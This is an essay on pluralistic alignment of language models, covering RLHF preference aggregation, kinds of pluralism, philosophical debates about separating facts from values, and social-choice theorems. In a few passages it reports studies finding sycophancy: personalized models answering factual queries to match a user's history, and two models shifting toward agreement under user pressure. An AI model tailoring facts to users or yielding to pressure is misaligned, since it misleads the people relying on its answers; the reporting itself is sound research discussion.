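# Shared facts and contested values in aligning language models to diverse perspectives

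## What it means to share facts and differ on values

Large language models answer questions for people who disagree, sometimes about facts, sometimes about values, and often about a mix of the two. Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values, and its standard methods have mostly assumed a single set of values. Pluralistic alignment instead means training or directing AI systems to serve people with differing values and perspectives. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) contrasts this idea with traditional machine learning, which assumes one ground truth for any given task. But many of the questions people ask a model do have one true answer, and a method built to respect differences of opinion can end up respecting disagreement about those questions too.

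### Training on human comparisons

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Developers then adjust it with human feedback, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Annotators see a prompt with two candidate answers and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a numerical score r. In the usual version, the probability that an annotator prefers answer y to answer y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

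The score depends on the prompt and the answer, not on who is judging. If two annotators differ because one misread the question, a single score is a reasonable way to average out the mistake. If they differ because one cares more about privacy and the other about safety, averaging treats that difference as error too, as if there were one true answer, and the result includes a trade-off between privacy and safety that nobody has stated.

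Training can nearly eliminate an answer that a large minority of annotators prefer. Suppose 60 in every 100 annotators prefer answer X to answer Y, and the model starts out giving the two equally often. The fitted scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. At the optimum of training, the model gives X and Y in the ratio 1.5^β to 1, where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. With β = 1, the model reproduces the annotators' 60–40 split. With β = 10, it gives X about 98 percent of the time.

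Halpern and colleagues show that with more than two candidate answers, unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently flexible reward model, the scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count, an old voting rule, would: by how often each answer beats a randomly drawn rival. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate, and its critics have long complained that it rewards blandness. One could defend that rule for a shared assistant, but developers who adopt it as a by-product of a statistical formula have not done so, and the annotators have not chosen it either. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that project managers and clients often decide which values annotators should put first.

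There is some direct evidence that alignment narrows the spread of models' answers. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) gave models survey questions before and after alignment and measured the distance between their answers and those of real populations, where zero is a perfect match. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and the distance rose in nearly every other comparison too. Those models are small and now old, but in his dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) again found that current training methods make models worse at matching a spread of human answers. The way developers combine ratings also matters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reduced toxic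 output roughly 53 percent more when they preserved disagreement among raters than when they took the majority vote.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model might do better, and most later work uses their terms. The dissertation illustrates all three with the question of whether governments may moderate content on public social media.

Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic reply would explain that many people object to government moderation because it endangers free speech, that others accept it to prevent terrorism, and that a few want it to reduce misinformation.

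Steerable pluralism means that a model adopts a requested perspective. For example, it would approve of moderating terrorist threats if asked to put security first, and reject moderation if asked to put free speech first.

Distributional pluralism means matching the spread of answers in a population. If 45 percent of the population a model is meant to represent would answer yes for public safety, 32 percent no for the sake of free speech, and 9 percent yes to prevent misinformation, the model would give those answers at the same rates over many runs.

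In *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford, Sorensen (2025) reported that current training increases Overton pluralism but often reduces distributional pluralism. He attributed the reduction to training on rewards, which he said pushes a model to give the top-scoring answer every time. In his example, models asked for a random number nearly always pick 7 because it looks the most random to annotators.

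In steerable pluralism, steering means shifting a model's answers towards a perspective by changing the wording of the prompt, training the model further or changing its internal activations while it runs. Personalization means adapting answers to one user's profile, history or stated preferences. Both differ, at least in intention, from sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear.

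### Factual, value and mixed questions

Whether any of this is desirable depends on the kind of question. The answer to a factual question depends on how the world is, even if nobody knows the answer or people disagree about it. "How many people will lose their jobs to automation by 2035?" is a factual question, though nobody can answer it yet. A value question is about what is good, right or more important, and it stays open even when people agree on all the relevant facts. Answering a mixed question, typically one about policy, requires both an estimate of the facts and a view of how much different goods matter.

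The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1908–1979) made a closely related distinction between disagreement in belief, where two people hold beliefs that cannot both be true, and disagreement in attitude, where they favour things that cannot both come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives his example of a boy who accepts everything his mother tells him about the dangers of football but still wants to play. In another of his examples, a union and a company in a wage dispute may disagree about how much the cost of living has risen or how much the company earns, but they also want different things, so they could agree on every figure and still disagree about wages.

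Stevenson also argued that moral judgments consist at least partly of attitudes, but one can use the distinction without accepting that view. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths, and they treat moral disagreement as a conflict of beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* explains. Calling something a value question means only that agreement on the non-moral facts would not settle it, and some answers may still be better than others.

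Real arguments usually mix claims about facts with judgments about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used an ensemble of language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast into five types of premise: claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions, and evaluations. In this analysis, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They differ on the causal questions of whether the gains will concentrate in few hands and whether the labour market will correct itself without new policy. They also differ on the evaluative questions of whether the transition is worth the loss of stability and whether a change that is good on average justifies government action. Koçak and colleagues presume that evidence could resolve the causal differences and that the evaluative ones would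 need negotiation.

Two of their findings complicate the scheme. Speakers left 42.5 percent of evaluative premises unstated, against about 9 percent of factual ones, so an argument that rests on both can easily look purely factual. Definitions also don't fit clearly into either category. For example, in the podcast's debate about AI companions, one guest accepted the other's figures on reduced loneliness but disputed whether comfort from an artificial partner was the good the figures were supposed to measure.

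### The proposal and the two failures

The proposal would hold a model to one set of facts for all users and let the value weights vary. A value weight is how much of one good a person or group would give up for a unit of another. Sorensen and colleagues write a trade-off between objectives as a weighted sum, f = w₁o₁ + … + wₙoₙ, and the dissertation gives the example of a model that moves from 0.2 × freedom + 0.8 × security to 0.8 × freedom + 0.2 × security. The proposal can use this form if the o's stand for the effects of a choice in the world, with the added condition that only the w's may change from one user to the next.

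Separate lines of research address differing values and shared facts. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, adapt a model's advice to a profile of the user's basic values, selecting the values relevant to each query. They report better personalization than when they supplied the user's demographic details or the whole profile. *TriAlign* (2026) addresses shared facts through "universal truth consistency", the requirement that a personalized model remain truthful and consistent across personas and social groups. For example, a health assistant may adapt its explanation to the patient but must still get the medical facts right.

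A model can make two mistakes. The first is to treat a contested value as settled, giving everyone an answer that depends on one group's priorities as though it followed from the facts. Averaging feedback encourages this. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes RLHF as smoothing over legitimate differences between groups, but notes that developers could combine feedback in ways that preserve them. The second mistake is to treat a fact as a matter of perspective and tell different users different things about what is true. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found personalized models answering factual queries in line with a user's history rather than the truth.

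A model that adapts more to its users is less likely to impose values on them, but it may also tailor facts to them. Adapting less risks the opposite. The proposal to share facts and differ on values is attractive because it could avoid both failures, provided a model can tell which parts of its answer should vary with the user.

### An invented example

A hypothetical city is considering a lower speed limit that would add 300,000 hours a year to residents' travel time and prevent 2 serious injuries. Everyone accepts both figures. People in group A would give up 200,000 hours to prevent one serious injury, and people in group B would give up 100,000.

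For A, preventing two injuries is worth 400,000 hours, which is more than the 300,000 lost to the limit, so A supports it. For B, preventing the same two injuries is worth 200,000 hours, so B opposes it. Neither group is mistaken about the roads. If B came to believe that the limit would prevent four injuries, then at 100,000 hours each, preventing them would be worth 400,000 hours, and B would support the limit without any change in its values.

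More generally, a group supports the limit when its weight multiplied by the number of injuries prevented exceeds 300,000. A's break-even point is 1.5 injuries and B's is 3. Both groups support the limit above 3 and oppose it below 1.5, but between those numbers they disagree even though they accept the same facts. A better estimate of the injuries prevented might therefore end the dispute or leave it unchanged.

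In this example, "How many injuries would the limit prevent?" is a factual question, "How much travel time is it worth giving up to prevent one?" is a value question, and "Should the city lower the limit?" is mixed. If a model's answer to all users is that the limit is a bad idea, it in effect uses a weight below 150,000 hours per injury, and a reader in group A cannot see this from the answer. If a model infers from a user's history that she belongs to group B and therefore answers that the limit would prevent only one injury, it gives her a false figure to match her politics. Under the proposal, both groups would get the same estimate of 2 injuries prevented and 300,000 hours of added travel time. If they then asked for advice in light of their own priorities, the model would recommend the lower limit to group A and advise group B against it.

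Suppose next that a user in group B produces a sound study showing 4 injuries. The model should revise its figure for both groups. If the user merely insists, the model should keep its figure. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) similarly argues that in conversations about contested values, disagreement should remain visible and a model should revise its position in response to reasons, not pressure. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both models shifted readily towards agreement with the user, and the quality of their revisions was low.

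A real case would be harder in several ways. The injury figure would be an estimate with a wide margin of error, and people might argue over which injuries count as serious. Some residents might refuse to say how many hours an injury is worth. Many philosophers who believe in a plurality of values think they would be right to refuse, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that their trade-off functions are incompatible with that view. The example also gives us the weights, whereas in practice a developer sees only that B opposes the limit. That could be because B gives injuries little weight or because B thinks the limit prevents few of them.

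### Kinds of evidence

Philosophical argument addresses whether there is a line between facts and values and how much the choice and description of facts depend on values, but it cannot measure how often a model crosses that line. Formal results prove what any rule for combining the beliefs and values of groups that differ on both must give up, but they hold only under their assumptions. Research on choices and ratings examines whether the data developers collect can be used to distinguish a person's beliefs from her values.

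Public decisions provide a rough trial of separating facts from values, since some agencies have had one group of people estimate effects and another decide how much weight each effect gets. A few cases cannot establish how well this would work in general, but they do show where it ran into difficulty. Researchers' methods and datasets show which questions they have treated as open to perspective. Experiments that vary a user's apparent values and check whether the factual answers change are needed to learn what trained models do. Studies of people on opposing sides can measure which answers they accept as fair, though people can accept a false answer. The rules that AI companies and the US government have written are evidence of where they mean to draw the line between facts and values, but not of whether the rules are followed.

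## Philosophical arguments about whether facts and values can be separated

### No "ought" from "is"

The case for separating facts from values usually starts with the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776), who held that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from premises that only describe how things are. In the speed-limit example, the figures of 2 serious injuries prevented and 300,000 hours of added travel do not entail that the city should or should not lower the limit. Either conclusion needs a further premise about what preventing an injury is worth. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, calls this a normative bridge premise and argues that no additional facts can supply it. The proposal to share facts relies on this separation, since it takes the bridge premise from the user and everything else from the evidence.

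Spizzirri applies the point to training data, where an annotator's choice looks the same whether it expresses an ethical commitment, a whim or a wish to conform. Developers can assume that people have a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, and estimate it from these choices. But he argues that this assumption is itself normative, because it presupposes that liberty, mercy and other goods all fit on one scale, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997) denied. If a user agrees with Berlin and refuses to trade injuries against hours, a model could describe both effects and leave the decision to her, but it could not work out which option fits her values better.

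Putnam (2002), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, pointed out that Hume's rule against inferring an "ought" from an "is" is not a rule of formal logic, unlike the rule that "A or B" does not entail "A and B". One can infer "you ought to do this" from "doing this would be good and not doing it would be bad". Defenders of Hume correctly answer that the premise was already a value judgment, but they know this from the sentence's meaning, not its form. Hume's rule therefore cannot be used to sort statements into factual and evaluative ones, and anyone who applies it, or trains a model to apply it, must already have another way of sorting them.

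The gap also does not show that value judgments are only feelings. Hume believed something close to that, but for a separate reason. He thought an idea represents a fact by resembling it, as a picture does, and he could find nothing in an act of ingratitude that the idea of wrongness resembled. He concluded that the wrongness comes from the blame an observer feels. As Putnam notes, Hume used the same argument to show that the mind adds the necessity linking a cause to its effect, and many philosophers who follow him on ethics reject the argument when it is applied to causation.

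### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Even if no "ought" follows from an "is", a single statement might both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call words like "cruel", "brave" and "rude" thick, in contrast to thin words like "good" and "wrong". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, applying a thick term seems to involve both evaluation and non-evaluative description. In Putnam's example, a parent who says that a child's teacher is very cruel has criticized the teacher without needing to add that he is a bad one. But a historian can also write that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions, a causal claim that evidence from the period could support or undermine.

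The usual reply is that a thick word has two separable parts, a description and an attitude. The British philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that "cruel" describes an act as causing deep suffering and adds that the act is wrong. Putnam counters that surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel, while someone who deliberately corrupts a talented young person, so that the talent comes to nothing, may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. "Suffering" is also not a neutral word for pain. Putnam draws too on the philosopher John McDowell, who doubted that competent speakers using such words are always tracking a feature of the world that is independent of anyone's values. To know which new cases count as cruel, or to tell bravery from recklessness, a speaker has to be able to imagine the point of view from which the word matters.

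Hare also had a simpler defence, that some thick words are just descriptive. He cited a classroom incident in which a boy hit a classmate who had spat in his face. When the teacher called the blow rude, the boy cheerfully agreed. Hare concluded that one can call an act rude without condemning it. Putnam replies that the boy may have thought the rudeness counted against hitting back but was outweighed by the spitting. Nobody needs to be told that going to a restaurant is sometimes right, but the same remark about rudeness is worth making, because rudeness normally counts against an act.

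Bernard Williams (1929–2003), another British philosopher, accepted, by Putnam's account, that "Peter is cruel" can be true, but only relative to some social world. He reserved absolute truth for what a completed physics could state independently of any observer's perspective. Putnam objects that "grass is green" fails this test as well. The economist Vivian Walsh, whom he quotes, adds that economists cannot ignore a shade of green that customers refuse to buy or a drought that ruins grassland. If a language model gave all its users only Williams's absolute truths, it could tell them almost nothing about speed limits or medicines.

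The philosophical dispute remains unsettled. In *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, Millgram rejects the distinction but doubts that thick concepts, which combine evaluation and description, refute it. He thinks the argument from thick concepts is too good to be true, because it draws a very controversial conclusion from the uncontroversial premise that people use words for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* still divides accounts of how evaluation and description combine into reductive and non-reductive ones.

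The proposal to share facts can work even if McDowell and Putnam are right that no value-free phrase covers cruel acts in general. A model that describes one prison does not need such a phrase. It can report that guards kept prisoners awake for four days and withheld water, which the prison's critics and defenders could both accept, and then explain why the critics call this cruel. However, a flat list of acts can make an atrocity sound milder than it was, and a reader may reasonably regard avoiding the word "cruel" as a judgment too. Even the speed-limit example contains the word "serious". An engineer could define a serious injury by nights spent in hospital, but that definition would leave out a year of anxiety after a crash, and someone has to decide whether that anxiety matters.

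### A distinction without a dichotomy

Putnam did not want to abolish all talk of facts and values, and he compared the pair with another, analytic and synthetic. An analytic statement, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what its words mean. The logical positivists, an influential school of the early twentieth century, held that every meaningful statement is either analytic or a factual claim that observation can test, and that ethical statements are neither. The American philosopher W. V. Quine attacked this scheme in the 1950s, arguing that one cannot divide the statements of physics into conventions and facts because considerations of both kinds shape the theory as a whole. He compared inherited knowledge to a grey fabric, black with fact and white with convention. Walsh later added that, for all the positivists could show, the fabric might also be red with values.

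Quine at first concluded that there was no distinction at all between analytic and synthetic statements. Putnam thought he had gone too far, since some statements are trivially true because of their meaning and others plainly are not, even though many fit neither description. An ordinary distinction need not apply to every case. It becomes a dichotomy when people insist that every statement must fall on one side or the other and that the statements on each side share a common nature. Putnam treats facts and values in the same way. One can usefully separate ethical judgments from others, as one can chemical judgments, but this shows nothing about the ultimate nature of ethical judgments or of the others.

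The proposal requires little more than the modest distinction. The speed-limit example includes a clear question of fact and a clear question of value. But a model cannot classify every sentence of an answer as either fact or value, and a training method that forces it to will produce arbitrary labels for sentences containing words like "cruel" or "reckless". For those sentences, it would be better to show the disagreement over the wording.

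Putnam also complained that people use "that's a value judgment" to end a discussion and even to stop thinking. The same complaint would apply to a model that identifies a value question, lists what each group believes and goes no further. The proposal lets value weights vary between users, but users can still ask for reasons to change them.

### How sure is sure enough

Even a factual claim in neutral words can involve values if it is uncertain. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He thought we should demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the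 Manhattan Project scientists had insisted on being beforehand that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk".

A short derivation makes the argument exact. Suppose a speaker thinks that a claim is true with probability p. Let L_false be the loss from asserting a falsehood and L_miss the loss from withholding a truth. If she asserts the claim, her expected loss is (1 − p) × L_false. If she withholds it, her expected loss is p × L_miss. Asserting is better when

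(1 − p) × L_false < p × L_miss,

which is the same as saying that p is greater than

p* = L_false / (L_false + L_miss).

The formula also works when correct choices carry some loss. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, noted that a choice between two acts depends only on how much better one is than the other in each possible situation. So L_false can stand for how much worse asserting is than withholding when the claim is false, and L_miss for how much worse withholding is than asserting when it is true.

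Two people who have seen the same evidence can both give a claim a probability of 0.7 and still differ on whether to assert it. Suppose one considers a false assertion nine times as bad as a missed truth, so she asserts a claim only if its probability is above 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. For her, asserting this claim has an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 and withholding it has one of 0.7, so she stays silent. The other considers both errors equally bad, so his threshold is 0.5. His expected loss is 0.3 if he asserts the claim and 0.7 if he withholds it, so he asserts it. Someone who heard only what they said might conclude that they disagreed about the facts, although they agree on the probability.

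Jeffrey thought scientists could avoid the problem by not accepting or rejecting hypotheses. For example, the claim that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, and a level of confidence that justifies injecting monkeys may be too low for children. If a scientist accepts or rejects the claim once and for all, her standard will be wrong for either the doctor or the vet. Adopting the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would be wrong for every less demanding use. Instead, she should give both of them the same probability and let each apply their own values. This is very close to the proposal for language models, which also answer the same question for people with different stakes.

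Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that to determine that the probability is 0.7 is to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.7, which requires another decision about whether the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the weightiest difficulties for his view, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confirmation for each.

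Rudner's answer is correct, but reporting probabilities still helps a great deal. Suppose the speaker says 0.7 when the best estimate was 0.68. That error changes a listener's decision only if her threshold for acting lies between the two numbers, so it doesn't affect listeners with thresholds of 0.5 or 0.9. If the speaker says only "yes", every listener with a threshold above 0.7 may act wrongly.

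A harder problem is that values can affect the evidence before anyone calculates a probability. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) examines research on whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer. In an influential 1978 study by Dow Chemical toxicologists, rats received dioxin for two years and pathologists then examined their livers for tumours. Other pathologists re-examined the same liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and each evaluation produced different counts. The seven experts in the 1990 review could not agree how to classify the abnormalities, so they decided by majority vote. Their count led Maine to relax its dioxin regulation.

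A pathologist who classifies every borderline growth as harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, and one who classifies them all as malignant will do the reverse. The first policy endangers public health, and the second imposes unnecessary costs on industry. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally spread such errors evenly across doses, but in this study the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, so the pathologists could tell the dose from the slides.

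The researchers also disagreed about whether there was a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer. With 50 rats in each group, the study could not have detected a 1 percent increase in cancer, so seeing no effect at the lowest dose did not settle the question. Countries that assumed a safe dose set their limits about 100 times higher than countries like the United States that did not. Anyone who uses a final probability of harm from such research is also relying on these choices. Douglas therefore rejects the suggestion that scientists can leave it to the users of their results to weigh the consequences of error, since the users never hear about most of the choices.

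Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but are never evidence themselves, and that wanting something to be true remains a bad reason to believe it. She also argues that values make little difference when there is almost no chance of error. The formula supports this, since a speaker should withhold a claim with a probability of 0.999 only if she considers a false assertion more than 999 times as bad as a missed truth. Inductive risk therefore does not justify a model telling different users different things about well-established findings.

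The debate over Rudner's argument affects how a model should handle uncertain claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to attack the argument but defends its conclusion for science advisers on practical grounds, including the form in which they have to communicate. A language model is in a similar position. It cannot attach a probability to every sentence, and a user who asks whether leftover rice is safe to eat probably wants a yes or a no. Whatever fixed level of caution its developers choose will suit some users' values better than others'. A model can give Jeffrey's doctor and vet the same probability and still advise one against the vaccine and the other in favour of it, provided it explains that a mistake would be worse in one case.

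### True statements and what they leave out

A model can also mislead with statements that are all true and certain. If a resident asks about the speed limit and the model replies only that the limit would add 300,000 hours of travel a year, she will probably assume that it has no comparable benefit. The British philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by the maxims that people expect each other to follow in conversation: to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. If listeners think a speaker has followed the maxims, they take her silence on a subject to mean that there was nothing important to mention. They also assume that she meant something by it when she seems to break a maxim. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* applies Grice's account to language models.

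Which facts are relevant depends partly on what people care about. The same paper observes that facts may not resolve a conflict of values because the disagreement is partly "about which facts matter and how". Suppose the lower limit would also make 5,000 homes quieter. Group C, like group B, would give up 100,000 hours to prevent one serious injury, but it also thinks the quiet is worth 150,000 hours. For C, the benefits come to 2 × 100,000 + 150,000 = 350,000 hours, which is more than the 300,000 lost, so C should support the limit. If the model's answer contains no false statements but leaves out the noise reduction, C will compare 200,000 hours with 300,000 and oppose the limit.

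A standard reply to arguments from selection, which Rudner reported and thought had some force, is that the choice of a research problem may depend on values but comes before the research and does not alter the result. Someone who cares nothing about noise can still measure it correctly. This reply defends shared facts well for narrow questions, because users who ask the same question can get the same answer. It works less well for broad questions. If a user asks whether the city should lower the noise limit, the model has to choose the narrower questions itself, and the user sees only the ones it chose.

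One possible rule is to include any fact that would change the decision of some affected group. In this example, injuries, hours and noise would all qualify, and the colour of the new road signs presumably would not. But to apply the rule, the model's developers must know what each group cares about, and they will leave noise out if nobody asks residents about it. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that people could be asked to make infinitely many comparisons, so choosing which to ask about already requires some theory of what values are. For example, to learn whether a person values integrity, one has to know that a choice between telling the truth and being kind would reveal it.

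*Pluralistic Repair* recommends two practices that would reduce the damage. In "scoping", a model states the limits of any view it expresses, and in "signalling", it points out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with the evidence. A reader who learns that an answer about a speed limit covered only travel time and injuries can ask what else the speed limit would affect. Someone must still judge which effects are relevant. The paper acknowledges a similar problem in its own method, which scores whether a model revises its position on principled grounds and so requires someone to decide what counts as principled.

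### Which authorities settle a fact

Some users will reject a complete, carefully worded estimate because they distrust whoever produced it. Putnam's discussion of epistemic values explains why it can be hard to persuade them. These are the standards people use to choose between theories, such as coherence, simplicity and past success in prediction. Putnam follows the American philosopher Roderick Firth in arguing that nobody can check these standards without relying on them. To find out whether simpler and more coherent theories are true more often, one would need to know which theories are true, and one learns that by applying the same standards. There may therefore be no neutral way to refute someone who relies instead on religious leaders, tradition or a political party's doctrine.

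Putnam thinks the justification is enough for most people, though it may be circular, and he does not infer that all authorities are equally good. People can also distrust a particular source without having different standards of evidence. If a resident claims that the city's engineers exaggerated the injury figures to win funding, she has made a factual claim, and both sides could compare the engineers' earlier forecasts with what happened. The dispute is about her standards of evidence only if she would accept no record of any kind.

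People can dispute a fact for different reasons, and a model should respond differently to each. The evidence may be weak, as when all toxicologists agree that 50 rats are too few to reveal a 1 percent increase in cancer. A model should then give every user the same wide range. In other cases, qualified people interpret the same evidence differently, as the seven pathologists did. Their disagreement is itself a fact, so the model should report it to everyone and explain what each interpretation assumes.

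Many people doubt that human activity has caused most of the recent global warming, though climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that it has. These doubts are evidence about public opinion but very weak evidence about the climate. If a model presents the range of reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism, that range should not widen just because a mistaken answer is popular. The model may still explain why people believe the mistaken answer.

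These categories are not always easy to apply. Anyone who builds a benchmark of disputed facts has to decide why each item is in dispute, and a company whose rules appeal to consensus has to decide whose agreement counts. An outsider might think the paper industry's pathologists were less independent than the others, or that the regulator's were. One can investigate this, but the investigation will again use epistemic standards that somebody could reject.

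### If some values are true

If moral realists are right and there is a fact about how many hours it is worth giving up to prevent a serious injury, a model that weighs time against injury differently for A and B gives at least one of them advice based on a mistake. Putnam defended a version of the claim that ethical judgments can be objective, comparing ethics with mathematics, where statements can be correct or incorrect without describing any objects in the world. He also said he knew that freedom of speech and concern for people of every nation and religion are better than the alternatives, though he had no metaphysical theory of how he knew it.

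The proposal is consistent with all this, because calling a question contested describes the people who disagree about it. Two residents may dispute how many injuries the limit would prevent, but they could agree in advance to try it for a year and count the injuries. They have no comparable way to find out how many hours an injury is worth, even if there is a correct number. A realist who is unsure of that number also has good reason not to build her best guess into a system that millions of people consult.

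A realist could object that many factual questions, such as what would have happened under a different policy, also have no decisive test, and that many moral arguments do change people's minds. Putnam cites the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, who argued that we should give up the idea of an ethical dispute that reason cannot resolve. Giving up this idea commits us only to the possibility of further discussion, not to resolving every dispute. On this view, facts and values differ in degree, and the decision to hold facts fixed and let values vary has to rest partly on moral and political reasons, such as respect for people's right to run their own lives.

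Those reasons have limits. A user's value weights might count injuries to one ethnic group as worth nothing, and a model should not recommend a speed limit on that basis. So the proposal must restrict which weights a model will use, and any restriction is a value judgment that the model's designers apply to everyone. Realists and non-realists both need such restrictions, but realists can say that some are correct, while non-realists have to defend them in some other way.

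### What argument cannot settle

The four arguments identify places where values can influence a factual answer: the choice of words, the level of confidence required, the selection of facts and the choice of sources. They cannot show how large that influence is. In Douglas's example, one disputed assumption was associated with a hundredfold difference in the permitted level of dioxin, but she finds it hard to imagine how an error in research on beams of atoms could matter to anyone outside the field. Rudner also acknowledged a limit of his argument, writing that whether working scientists actually make value judgments at a given point "cannot be settled from the armchair".

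The same applies to language models. Suppose a model tells one user that a chemical is safe and another that it is not. It may have used a different probability of harm for each user, which the proposal forbids. Or it may have used the same probability but different thresholds, which the proposal allows if the model explains them. It may also have mentioned different studies. These possibilities are philosophically distinct, but to find out which one occurred, somebody has to ask the model for its probabilities and compare the answers.

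## Formal results on combining groups that differ in beliefs and values

A model that advises a city council on a road's speed limit has to combine the residents' views instead of answering each resident separately, because the road can have only one limit. Economists have proved theorems about how to combine views. In these theorems, each person or group has a probability for every relevant event and a utility function that scores each possible outcome. A group prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its scores weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. Because this description separates beliefs (the probabilities) from values (the utilities), one can work out what happens when groups differ on either or both.

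### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked how an observer should rank options on behalf of a whole society. He considered lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities that everyone accepts. Suppose that the members and the observer all rank lotteries by expected utility. Suppose also that whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the observer is indifferent too. Harsanyi proved that the observer's utility for any outcome x must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant that affects no choice:

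U₀(x) = w₁U₁(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

If the observer must also follow unanimous preferences, no weight has to be negative.

The indifference condition means that the observer's score for a lottery can depend only on the members' expected utilities. If a lottery gives an even chance of lottery A or lottery B, each member's expected utility is halfway between her expected utilities from A and from B, and the observer's score must also be halfway between the scores for A and B. The same is true for any other odds. A function that preserves all such mixtures is linear, so the score is a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant. With weights of 2 and 1, for example, an option that gives the first group 3 more units of utility and the second 5 fewer raises the total by 1.

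Each weight w sets how much a group counts. The group's tradeoffs between goods, such as how many hours it would give up to prevent an injury, are already part of its utility function. The theorem does not determine w. Mongin and Pivato (2019) also note in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* that economists still dispute whether Harsanyi's result supports utilitarianism.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, object that assuming common lotteries is too restrictive because it rules out disagreement about probabilities. They observe that everyone wants peace and prosperity, but that people have very different views about how to achieve them.

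### When two disagreements cancel out

Economists model differing beliefs with a framework developed by the statistician Leonard Savage. In it, an option's outcome depends on uncertain events, and each person assigns her own probabilities to them. People can then agree on a choice for incompatible reasons.

Suppose a policy would help one group and hurt another, depending on whether an event E occurs, such as a rise in fuel prices.

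| | If E occurs | If E does not occur | Group's probability of E | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +10 | −20 | 0.9 | +7 |
| Group 2 | −20 | +10 | 0.1 | +7 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | | |

Group 1 expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and group 2, which holds the opposite belief, also expects 7. Both approve of the policy, although it will lower their combined total by 10 whatever happens.

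The total gives the two groups equal weight, but it would be negative in both events for any weights between 1:2 and 2:1. A more basic problem, whatever the weights, is that no single probability of E would justify both groups in approving the policy. It is a good prospect for group 1 only if that probability is above 2/3, and for group 2 only if it is below 1/3.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015; written in 1997) uses "spurious unanimity" to describe agreement that rests on conflicting reasons. The Pareto principle requires society to prefer whatever all its members prefer, but Mongin argued that it has no force in such cases. He imagined a poor, traditional country that might build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and newcomers that their way of life will disappear, which they would welcome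 because they consider it backward. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without endangering it, because they think their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses. An international organization has offered to pay for the bridge if everyone agrees. Mongin thinks the organization should not treat their agreement as a reason to pay, though he does not conclude that it should refuse.

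Gilboa and colleagues use the example of a duel between two gentlemen. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so he prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Both prefer the duel, so each must think his own chance is above 5/6, and they cannot both be right.

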